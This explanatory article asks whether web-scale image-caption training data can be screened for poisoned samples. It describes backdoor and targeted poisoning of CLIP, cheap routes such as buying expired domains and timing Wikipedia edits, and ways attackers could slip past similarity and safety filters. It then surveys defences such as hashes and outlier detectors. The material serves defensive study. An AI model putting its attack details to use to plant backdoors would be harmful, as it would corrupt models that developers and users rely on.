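# Is it feasible to screen training data for poisoned samples before training a frontier model?

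## Poisoned image-caption data and the argument that screening costs too much

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers collect most of this data from the public web, where anyone can post, and an attacker who slips in a few hundred malicious samples can make the model behave in ways its developer never intended. An obvious countermeasure is poison screening, which means removing samples that look malicious before training begins. Developers of frontier models (the largest and most capable systems of their time) rarely do this, and a common explanation is that it costs too much. Much of the evidence for and against that explanation comes from models that learn from images and captions, especially CLIP.

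### How CLIP learns

OpenAI published CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) in 2021. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers representing that input, and training adjusts the encoders until an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query, which roughly balanced the subjects.

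The first version of CLIP was trained to predict the exact words of each caption, and it learned slowly. Matching whole captions to images worked far better. Training runs in batches of N image-caption pairs. For each image, the model compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of all N captions, and the loss (the number that training reduces) is small when the image's own caption is the closest match. The model also compares each caption with all N images in the same way. CLIP used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch has more than a billion possible pairings, of which 32,768 are real.

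Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

where $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of the j-th image and the j-th caption, both scaled to length one, and the angle brackets stand for their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each fraction is the probability that the model gives to the correct match among the N candidates. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates close candidates. At CLIP's starting value of 0.07, a caption with a similarity 0.1 higher than a rival's gets about four times the rival's probability.

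Once trained, CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the model picks the class whose caption most closely matches the image.

The training procedure does not check whether captions are true. Suppose an attacker takes 300 unrelated photographs, pastes the same small checkered square into the corner of each, and gives them all captions about bananas. For each pair, moving the image embedding towards the caption embedding lowers the loss. Because the photographs share only the square and the captions share little besides bananas, an encoder that treats the square as a sign of bananas lowers the loss on all 300 pairs at once. Clean data does not correct this association, since ordinary photographs do not contain the square.

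Bansal and colleagues measured how such training changes the embeddings. They added a trigger to 500 ImageNet photographs and compared the embedding of each original with that of its altered copy. In a cleanly trained CLIP model, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the poisoned model, the similarity was about 0.19, and the altered photographs formed their own cluster. The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the attack as changing the geometry of the embedding space as well as the model's final decisions. A detector can therefore look for traces of poison in the embeddings.

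### Backdoors and targeted poisoning

The square and the bananas together form a backdoor. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger, then gives the output the attacker chose. Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker picks one image, such as a photograph of a lighthouse, and plants copies of it with captions about basketball, so that the model later mistakes that photograph for a basketball but still recognizes other lighthouses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, draws the same distinction in its guide to attacks on machine learning.

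Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to try both attacks on this kind of model. They trained CLIP models with a mid-sized image encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), which has about 3 million captioned web images, and on 15 million pairs from YFCC, a larger photograph collection. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random image and a random ImageNet class, and planted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Three poisoned pairs in CC3M, a rate of 0.0001%, made the model put the chosen image in the chosen class 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in the YFCC data, the same rate, the attack worked 20% of the time.

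Backdoors took more poisoned pairs, because the model has to learn a rule that covers any image with the trigger. With 300 poisoned pairs in CC3M, or 0.01%, the model assigned about half of the test images with the trigger to the attacker's class. (The paper gives its lowest backdoor rate as 0.0005%, but its plot starts at 150 pairs, which is 0.005% of 3 million.) The trigger was a 16 by 16 pixel patch on a 224 by 224 image, about 0.5% of its area. A 4 by 4 patch already had some effect, but a 2 by 2 patch had none. None of the poisoned models did significantly worse on ordinary images, so a developer who only checked accuracy would have seen nothing wrong.

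Training on a false image-caption pair can move the image embedding towards the caption or the caption embedding towards the image, and only the first helps an attacker who wants to control how the model represents images. Carlini and Terzis therefore used a varied set of captions, because it is simpler for the model to change how it treats one patch than how it treats dozens of different sentences. An attacker can find these captions by searching the dataset for existing ones that mention the target, so they need not look unusual to someone screening the data.

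The most important result for a developer with a much larger dataset is that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data, at least over the range tested. Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 while varying the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million, and the strength of the backdoor hardly changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, it held up until the dataset reached about a million and then weakened. A developer therefore cannot assume that a bigger corpus dilutes the poison. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never picked up the backdoor, one with 5 million did so in some runs, and one with 30 million did so every time. All of these are tiny by the standards of frontier models, and the experiments did not directly test models a thousand times larger.

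The results look much more alarming when more of the data is poisoned. Bansal and colleagues planted 1,500 poisoned pairs in CC3M, five times as many, and a similar patch trigger then worked on 99.9% of test images. When they kept every caption true by adding the trigger only to images whose captions already mentioned bananas, the attack still worked on 84%.

### Getting the samples into the dataset

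These experiments assume that the attacker can place samples in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to do this. Publishers of large image-caption datasets distribute a list of web addresses and captions instead of the images, partly for copyright reasons and partly because the images would fill hundreds of terabytes. Each developer then downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, and anyone who buys such a domain can choose the images that later downloads receive from it.

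At 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 images. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) gives the price as $10, but the domain study itself gives $60. The domain study also estimates what $1,000 would buy. The last column of the table multiplies the study's minimum shares by the size of each dataset.

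| Dataset | Pairs | Share on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

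Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and that day someone could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired in that time.

The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, which is fixed in the published list. To test whether the attack still works under this limit, Carlini and colleagues found purchasable images whose captions already mentioned a suitable target, replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained a CLIP model on the result. The targeted attack succeeded 60% of the time. A second attack, meant to make a harmless picture trigger the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, succeeded more than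 90% of the time. These results are the best evidence that the earlier findings hold on a dataset over a hundred times larger than CC3M, although they come from one trained model and no trigger-based backdoor was tested.

The researchers returned an error page to every visitor to the domains they bought, so no one received poisoned data from them. Using the server logs, they counted more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have tampered with. They also searched CC3M and LAION-400M for signs that someone had already carried out this attack, and found none. NIST lists real cases of poisoning, including the chatbot Tay and Gmail's spam filter, but those systems kept learning from what users sent them after release. A checksum published with each image would expose a later swap, but not an image that was already malicious when the dataset's makers first recorded it.

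### How to measure a screen

Four numbers describe how well a screen works, and a dataset of twelve image-caption pairs, two of them poisoned, can illustrate them. A detector gives each pair a suspicion score between 0 and 1. The poisoned pairs score 0.9 and 0.6, one clean pair scores 0.7, and the other nine score below 0.6. The developer removes every pair that scores above 0.65, which takes out one poisoned pair and one clean one.

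Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the screen removes, here one of two, or 50%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples that it removes, here one of ten, or 10%. Both depend on where the developer sets the cut-off. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. The poisoned sample scores higher in nineteen of the twenty possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.95. Random guessing would give 0.5. The attack success rate (ASR) measures the trained model rather than the screen. If the developer trains on the ten remaining samples, shows the model 200 images with the trigger, and the model classifies 30 of them as the attacker's class, the ASR is 15%.

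Because poison is rare, a screen with an AUROC of 0.95 can still remove far more clean data than poisoned data. At the same recall and FPR, screening a copy of CC3M that contains 300 poisoned pairs would remove 150 of them and about 300,000 clean pairs, or 2,000 clean pairs for every poisoned one.

High recall does not guarantee a low attack success rate, either. A screen that caught three quarters of those 300 pairs would leave 75, and Carlini and Terzis still measured a clear effect of the trigger on the embeddings with 75 poisoned pairs when the patch was always in the same corner.

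### The cost argument

Nobody seems to have published the case against screening as a single argument. Its parts appear in papers on attacks and defences, often as a remark in passing. Put together in their strongest form, they are these:

1. The corpus is too large for people to inspect.
2. Scoring every sample automatically takes too much computing.
3. The defender does not know the trigger, the target or the poison rate.
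4. Removing everything suspicious throws away useful data.

The argument is stronger than the list may suggest, because each premise rules out a way around another. A developer who cannot hire enough inspectors will turn to software. If the software is too expensive to run on everything, the developer could run it only on the data most likely to contain poison, but cannot identify that data without knowing what the attacker is after. The remaining option is a crude filter that removes anything odd, which takes little computing but also discards clean data. "Too expensive" can therefore refer to computing, human labour or lost data.

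Researchers dismiss human inspection more readily than other forms of screening. Carlini and colleagues call it "infeasible to manually curate" datasets of this size. At five seconds per pair, one person would need about 280 working years to check 400 million pairs, and about 1,600 to check the 2.3 billion in LAION-2B-en. Carlini and Terzis add that uncurated data is attractive because nobody has to pay for labelling, which cost an estimated several million dollars for ImageNet, and that manual review would cancel this saving. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), a critical study of LAION-400M, contrasts the dataset makers' estimate that $5,000 would pay for another billion pairs with the cost of filtering them as carefully as smaller datasets had been, which could be far higher.

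The difficulty in screening image-caption data is its volume. For attacks that replace the caption, Bansal and colleagues think a person looking at a poisoned pair would easily notice the mismatch. Carlini and Terzis rule out manual review, but in the same passage they say automatic filters remain possible and call for someone to develop them.

The plainest statement that screening takes too much computing comes from work on text. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes an attempt to find poisoned training samples by sending each one to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Each call took about 45 seconds, which the paper describes as "impractical for industry scale datasets". If the calls ran one after another, screening CC3M would take more than four years, and screening 400 million samples would take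 about 570 years. This method is slow because it uses a large model to read each sample.

Another worry is about methods that learn to spot poison by training on it. According to *A Chaos Driven Metric for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2025), training a model on the suspect data, finding the triggers and then training again on the cleaned data "would require significant computational resources". At worst, the developer has to do the whole training run twice. Huang and colleagues criticise only one earlier detector, which scales poorly to web data because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every image. *BadCLIP++* (2026) credits a defence called SafeCLIP with removing backdoors almost completely, but "at an impractically high cost". This doesn't support the argument against screening, because SafeCLIP modifies the training procedure, and a screen that runs before training may cost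 much more or much less.

Researchers in this area usually assume that the defender knows little about the attack. In Huang and colleagues' version, the defender controls the training but does not know the poison rate, the trigger or the target, or whether any given pair is clean. NIST cites a theoretical result that, without some assumption about the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a checkered square that goes with bananas is statistically much like a yellow curve that goes with bananas. NIST also notes that cleaning works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks, and it warns that finding poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult". A developer who does not know whether there are 30 poisoned pairs or 30,000 also has no obvious point at which to stop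 removing pairs.

The DeepSeek-R1 experiment again has the starkest numbers for lost data. The model flagged 43.9% of the clean samples, many of them because their reasoning was muddled or wrong, which is common in useful training data. On one of the poisoned sets it caught 63.8% of the poison, so a developer who removed every flagged sample would lose nearly half the clean data and keep more than a third of the poison.

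Research unrelated to poisoning suggests that filtering image-caption data too strictly can make models worse. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) describes a test of several cut-offs for the similarity between image and caption. Captioning improved as the cut-off rose to 0.3 but got worse at 0.35, which left almost no training data. Odd and badly captioned pairs also have some value. Carlini and Terzis point out that models trained on noisy web data handle unfamiliar kinds of image better than models trained on ImageNet alone. Carlini and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier critics of LAION-400M that filters applied without attention to context tend to remove the experiences of marginalised people.

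## What developers already filter, and what those filters miss

Developers of image-caption datasets filter their data heavily. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes cutting about 50 billion image-caption pairs from the web to just under 6 billion, and later projects discarded a similar share. But developers filter for quality and offensive content, and an attacker's samples can pass both checks.

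*Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) lists the filters used to build twelve datasets released between 2011 and 2022. The filters check format, text quality, image content, offensive material and the match between image and caption. None checks for planted samples. Some would still catch poisoned samples by accident, so a poison screen only has to catch the ones they miss.

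### A pipeline step by step

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) document one large pipeline in detail. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt-text, the short description a page supplies for people who cannot see the image. The last row of the table shows the finished dataset, DataComp-1B.

| Step | Pairs remaining |
|---|---|
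| List images with captions and remove repeated entries | about 88 billion |
| Try to download some of them | about 40 billion attempted |
| Keep successful downloads | about 16.8 billion |
| Remove sexual and toxic content | about 13.6 billion |
| Remove near-duplicates of test images | about 13.1 billion |
| Take a random subset | 12.8 billion |
| Apply the similarity and image-content filters | 1.4 billion |

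Gadre and colleagues judged each filter by the accuracy of a CLIP model trained on the pairs it kept. That accuracy doesn't measure what share of poisoned pairs the filter removed, so we can only infer each filter's effect on poison from how it works.

Downloading removes poison only by chance. The team shuffled the 88 billion entries and tried to download fewer than half of them. An attacker who had planted 300 pairs could expect about 136 to reach the download stage, and planting 700 would make up for the loss. Format rules are also easy to satisfy. For LAION-5B, Schuhmann and colleagues dropped captions of fewer than five characters and images smaller than 5 kilobytes, and adding a small checkered square to an image doesn't make the pair fail either rule. They also removed "potentially malicious" images, which they list alongside oversized and redundant ones. This suggests they were checking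 for files that could harm the downloading software, not for poison.

Comparing all the images with one another and removing duplicates could weaken targeted poisoning by reducing the attacker's many copies to one. Gadre and colleagues removed only repeated combinations of web address and caption, so copies with different captions would survive. They searched for near-duplicates only of images in their test sets, to keep the tests fair. A backdoor does not need copies, because 300 different photographs can carry the same square.

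The similarity cut-off probably removes the most poison. Schuhmann and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP model to embed the image and caption of every English pair, and dropped pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28. For other languages they used a multilingual version and a cut-off of 0.26. This step removed about 90% of the pairs. An unrelated photograph with a caption about bananas should score low, so the crudest attacks would lose most of their samples. The cut-off offers little protection if the attacker adds the square only to photographs of bananas. Bansal and colleagues found that this variant still works. OpenAI's model is also public, so an attacker can score pairs in advance and plant only those that pass.

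For DataComp-1B, Gadre and colleagues used a similarity cut-off that kept the top 30% of pairs, together with a filter that kept images resembling ImageNet photographs. Photographs of everyday objects can pass both, with or without a trigger. Another filter they tried kept only English captions that contained the name of an ImageNet class. "Banana" is one of those classes, so this filter would have removed about three quarters of the pool but kept the attacker's banana captions, roughly quadrupling the poison rate.

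When the length of training is fixed, strict filtering also increases how often the model trains on any poison that remains. Gadre and colleagues fixed training at 12.8 billion samples, so a model trained on the whole pool processed each pair once, while one trained on DataComp-1B processed each pair about nine times. If repetition strengthens a backdoor, a filter that misses the poison could make the attack more effective.

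Safety classifiers look for harmful content, and a photograph with a square in the corner contains none. Gadre and colleagues removed 19% of their downloads at this step. Schuhmann and colleagues filtered out illegal material but only tagged other offensive content, so that users of the dataset could decide whether to remove it. More recent work uses much larger classifiers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Toxicity in Image-Text Pretraining Datasets*, Kanjula, Guthikonda and colleagues (2025) screened 558,000 pairs used to train LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They ran LlavaGuard, a safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, on the images, had a language model review its findings, and used a smaller classifier on the captions. They removed 7,531 pairs, or 1.3%, but left checking how many really were toxic to future work.

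Dropping images already labelled unsafe could stop one known attack. Carlini and colleagues wanted a harmless picture to set off Stable Diffusion's safety filter, so they used it to replace images that the LAION-400M index had labelled unsafe, and kept the original captions. Removing every entry with that label would also remove the poisoned pairs. But a developer who ignored the label and ran an image classifier on the new download would keep them, because the picture itself is harmless.

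Filters that detect text inside images could catch some triggers made of words. In *Filtering, Distillation, and Hard Negatives for Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Radenovic, Dubey and colleagues (2023) removed images that displayed part of their own caption, because a model can match such pairs by reading instead of recognizing objects. They estimated that up to 30% of LAION pairs had this problem. If an attacker wrote "banana" across a photograph to raise its similarity score, this filter would probably remove the pair. The team also required captions to describe an action, which excludes "a photo of a banana" but not "a boy eating a banana". Their filters removed almost 80% of the data, but an attacker could meet the caption requirement just by describing an action.

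### Learned quality filters

Developers can also train a model to do the filtering. In *Data Filtering Networks* (2023), Fang, Jose and colleagues trained a small CLIP model on 357 million pairs of images and human-verified captions, then refined it on several smaller datasets. They used it to score the 12.8 billion pairs in the DataComp pool and kept the top 15%. A CLIP model trained on those pairs classified 81.4% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 79.2% for the same kind of model trained on DataComp-1B. Training the filter took less than a fiftieth as much compute as training the CLIP model.

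Fang and colleagues scored each image-caption pair separately to make filtering fast. A filter that does this cannot detect that 300 unrelated photographs contain the same square, which may be the only suspicious thing about them if their captions are true. Similarity cut-offs and safety classifiers have the same weakness.

A learned filter can also inherit problems from its own training data. Fang and colleagues trained filters on 10 million pairs each, gradually replacing pairs from Conceptual 12M, a fairly clean dataset, with raw web data. With even a small portion of raw data, the filters selected datasets that were only slightly better than unfiltered data. No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that the data used to train a filter needs the most protection. Conceptual 12M would be a risky choice, since an attacker could cheaply buy control of thousands of its images.

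Developers were still using this kind of filter in 2025. *MobileCLIP2* (2025) describes switching training data from DataComp-1B to DFN-5B, a larger dataset that Fang and colleagues had built with their filter. In experiments on 12 million pairs from each dataset, the switch improved results by up to 1.4%.

These projects also suggest that removing data does not always make models worse. With training compute held constant, Gadre and colleagues' model reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet when trained on all 12.8 billion pairs and 79.2% when trained on the best 1.4 billion. Even random removal had little effect until only a small fraction of the pool was left. A poison screen that wrongly removed a tenth of the clean data might therefore do little damage, provided its mistakes did not fall mainly on rare subjects. But removing too much can hurt when the pool is small. When Gadre and colleagues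 started with 12.8 million pairs, keeping 1.4 million gave worse results than keeping 3.8 million.

### Undisclosed filtering

It is harder to find out how frontier developers filter their data. OpenAI released its CLIP models but not the 400 million pairs behind them, and Gadre and colleagues note that many leading datasets are proprietary. Radenovic and colleagues write that the cleaning methods behind such datasets are often "unclear or primitive". If a developer publishes a technical report without mentioning poison screening, it may not do any, or it may keep its screening secret because publishing the details would help attackers get past it. For open datasets, the omission is stronger evidence that no screening took place, since a team that publishes its pipeline has little reason to leave out a step.

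The outputs of finished models give some indirect evidence about other kinds of filtering. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues tested 17 openly released image generators dating from October 2022 to early 2026 (*No Safe Dose*, 2026). The share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while depictions of self-harm increased, which is consistent with companies filtering sexual content more carefully than other unsafe content. Tests like this could not show whether a developer had screened for poisoned samples, because the prompts would not contain an attacker's trigger.

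Apertus, a Swiss language model released in September 2025, is one of the few large models whose developers published their data pipeline. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that most of the model's training data came from established archives or direct transfers. A developer who obtains data this way also receives any poison that the archives failed to remove. Converting the full dataset into tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, took about 60 node hours (a node is one machine in the cluster), while training the largest model took more than 6 million GPU hours. Reading an entire corpus once therefore takes little compute, although scoring it with a neural network takes more.

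### What remained after safety filtering

Friedrich and colleagues also tested how much filtering can achieve by training the same image generator on datasets that differed only in size and in the share of unsafe images, such as violent or sexual ones. LlavaGuard had labelled 96,000 of their 7.94 million images (1.2%) unsafe. They removed all of these for the cleanest dataset and duplicated unsafe images in others to raise the share. Each model then generated images from 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were adversarial, meaning designed to elicit unsafe images.

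| Unsafe training images | Unsafe outputs, all prompts | Adversarial prompts | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering helped, but even the model trained without any images labelled unsafe produced many unsafe images. Classifier mistakes explain only part of this. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, the share of unsafe outputs fell to 13.6%. When they trained on filtered photographs from the web instead of mostly computer-generated images, it rose to 23.1%. They think the model can combine elements of safe images into unsafe ones.

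This finding is weak evidence about whether poison screening would work. A model can learn what a violent scene looks like from harmless pictures of people and weapons, but those pictures would not teach it to associate a checkered square with bananas. If a screen removed every poisoned pair, the model should not learn the backdoor.

When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million, unsafe outputs rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The images' share of the data mattered more than their number, the reverse of what Carlini and Terzis found for backdoors. This is probably because the model also learns what people and bodies look like from safe images, so adding more of them dilutes the effect of the unsafe ones. Clean photographs don't dilute a backdoor in this way because the model learns nothing about the trigger from them.

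The results on image quality are more relevant to poison screening. The model trained on filtered data scored 28.1 on a standard measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones, and the model trained on unfiltered data scored 27.9 (lower is better). Two other measures also showed no meaningful difference. However, the filter had removed only 1.2% of the images, so a much stricter screen might still reduce image quality. The team ran LlavaGuard on all 7.94 million images using four GPUs, which shows that labelling every image with a large model is practical at this scale.

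### Checking the source instead of the sample

The pipeline's filters check each image as it was when the dataset's makers collected it. An attacker who later buys an expired domain and replaces the image hosted there avoids all these filters, unless the developer runs them again after downloading.

Cryptographic hashes close this route. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one pixel of an image produces a completely different code. The dataset's makers publish the hash of each original image, and the developer discards any download whose hash doesn't match. The check takes almost no computing. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the makers of six datasets, including CC3M, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M, began publishing image hashes, and Gadre and colleagues did the same for DataComp. Three datasets released after that report lacked hashes.

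Published hashes protect a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. They added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests their domains received.

Checking images against their original hashes can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the images still online, a higher share than the 43.9% of clean samples that DeepSeek-R1 flagged. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites often resize or compress their images.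 A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep many of these images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Developers lose less data if they download a new dataset soon after its release, and lose none if they obtain a stored copy of the original images.

Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia and similar sites quickly, but datasets use periodic snapshots of these sites, and a malicious edit present when a snapshot is taken stays in it permanently. English Wikipedia's snapshots copied articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within 30 minutes. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits such as bans on the attacker's accounts. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about 90% of them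 from an edit made at an arbitrary moment. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it.

Hashes do not help if an attacker posts poisoned pairs on an ordinary website before the crawl, because the dataset's makers will compute the hashes from the poisoned images. Hashes added years after the original crawl may also come from images that someone has already swapped.

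A developer could accept images only from trusted websites, but Carlini and colleagues consider any choice of trusted sites for a crawl as broad as Common Crawl "ad-hoc at best". They suggest keeping an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control more sites, but this would also discard every photograph that appears on only one website.

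## Screening with a model trained on the suspect data

Quality filters score each sample separately, so they miss a trigger that looks suspicious only when it recurs across hundreds of images. A model trained on the whole dataset does learn such patterns, which is why backdoor attacks work. In some detection methods, the developer therefore trains a scoring model on the unscreened data, lets it learn any backdoor, and then looks for samples that it learned unusually fast or represents oddly. The developer leaves those samples out when training the final model.

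### Methods from image classification

Researchers first built such detectors for classifiers, which learn from images that each have one label from a fixed list. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, tracked how quickly classifiers learn poisoned images. They used nine attacks to poison 10% of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In every case, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. Poisoned images are easier to learn because the trigger is a simple cue that always goes with the same label, while real cats and lorries vary a lot.

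Li and colleagues found that removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work, because some poisoned images still have a high loss and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. If training continues for long enough, many clean images also reach a low loss. The team therefore changed the training to push an image's loss back up whenever it dropped below 0.5. Clean images stayed near that level, while many poisoned ones fell below it because the model learned them so quickly. The team then set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and spent the rest of training making the model unlearn them. Unlearning that 1% removed the backdoor even when half of the data was poisoned.

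This method makes two assumptions that don't hold for web captions. The first is that the developer sets aside far fewer images than the attacker has poisoned. If an attacker has poisoned 230 of 2.3 million image-caption pairs (0.01%), setting aside 1% would remove 23,000 pairs, nearly all of them clean. The second is that the trigger always goes with one class. CLIP has no classes, and an attacker can use dozens of different captions for the same target. A pair's loss in CLIP also depends on the other captions in the batch, so it is a noisier sign of how well the model has learned that pair.

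Another approach is to ask how much of an image the model needs. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, call their version Cognitive Distillation. For each image $x$, they search for a mask $m$ that keeps as few pixels as possible without changing the model's output $f$:

$$\min_m \; \|f(x)-f(x_{cp})\|_1+\alpha\|m\|_1+\beta\,TV(m), \qquad x_{cp}=x\odot m+(1-m)\odot\delta$$

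Here $x_{cp}$ is the image with everything outside the mask replaced by random noise $\delta$. The first term keeps the output the same, the second keeps the mask small, and the third keeps it smooth. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the three.

On a clean photograph, the mask covered much of the main object. On poisoned images it was small, even when the trigger covered the whole picture, because the classifier had learned only the easiest part of the trigger. When the researchers cut the triggers in eight full-image attacks down to about 40% of the image, the attacks worked nearly as well. A developer can therefore flag images with unusually small masks.

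Huang and colleagues, largely the same team that developed Cognitive Distillation, criticise it in their CLIP study for solving a separate optimisation problem for every image. Each mask takes many passes through the model, while an ordinary filter needs one. Their experiments also showed that detectors designed for classifiers can fail on CLIP. One likely reason is that a CLIP embedding carries more information than a class label. Captions mention settings, colours and people, so the mask for a poisoned image may have to keep more of the picture.

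### Why poisoned images have distant neighbours

For CLIP, Huang and colleagues used a much simpler signal, the distance between an image's embedding and those of other images. Bansal and colleagues had found that images with the trigger form their own cluster in a poisoned model. If the trigger is a checkered square, adding it to a photograph of a harbour moves the photograph's embedding away from those of other harbour photographs and towards those of other images with the square.

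Clean images usually have close neighbours, because web data contains thousands of pictures of most everyday subjects. In a random batch of a few thousand images, an ordinary photograph of a dog will probably have other dogs nearby. A poisoned image is most similar to other poisoned images, but these are so few that a random batch rarely contains another one. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are then clean images that are some distance away. Huang and colleagues call this "sparsity" in the local neighbourhood.

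The low poison rate that makes an attack easy to carry out therefore also makes it easier to detect. The method partly addresses the objection that the defender doesn't know the trigger or the target, since it requires neither. It assumes only that the poison is rare and that the scoring model has learned to represent it differently from clean data.

### Three ways to measure isolation

The simplest score is the distance from an image $q$ to its k-th nearest neighbour, written $k\text{-dist}(q)$. A large distance suggests an isolated image. But clean images of some subjects are also far apart, so a fixed cut-off would flag them.

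The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the image with its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

$NN_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of $q$. The score is about 1 when $q$ is about as far from these neighbours as they are from the images nearest to them, and well above 1 when $q$ is much farther away.

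Dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO) adds a further correction. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, start from the fact that density depends on volume as well as distance. Doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by four, while doubling the radius of a sphere multiplies its volume by eight. The same distance ratio therefore means a bigger difference in density where the data varies in more directions. Product photographs on a white background may differ in only a few ways, for example, and street scenes in many. DAO raises each ratio to the power of the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), an estimate of the number of directions in which the data varies near the neighbour $o$:

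$$\text{DAO}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in NN_k(q)}\left(\frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}$$

$$\text{LID}(o)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\in NN_k(o)}\log\frac{\text{dist}(o,p)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}\right)^{-1}$$

For example, with k = 2, a poisoned image that lies 0.8 from neighbour A and 1.0 from neighbour B has a k-dist of 1.0. A's two nearest neighbours are 0.3 and 0.5 away, and B's are 0.2 and 0.4 away, so A's k-dist is 0.5 and B's is 0.4. The poisoned image's SLOF is the average of 1.0/0.5 and 1.0/0.4, which is 2.25.

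To calculate DAO, we also need the dimensionalities of A and B. For A, the logarithms of 0.3/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 average about −0.26, which gives an LID of 3.9. The same calculation for B gives 2.9. DAO is the average of 2^3.9 and 2.5^2.9, which is about 14.6 when calculated with unrounded exponents. We can now consider a clean image elsewhere in the data, with a k-dist of 0.5, whose two neighbours have the same spacing as A and B.

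| Score | Poisoned image | Clean image |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to second neighbour | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SLOF | 2.25 | 1.13 |
| DAO | 14.6 | 1.45 |

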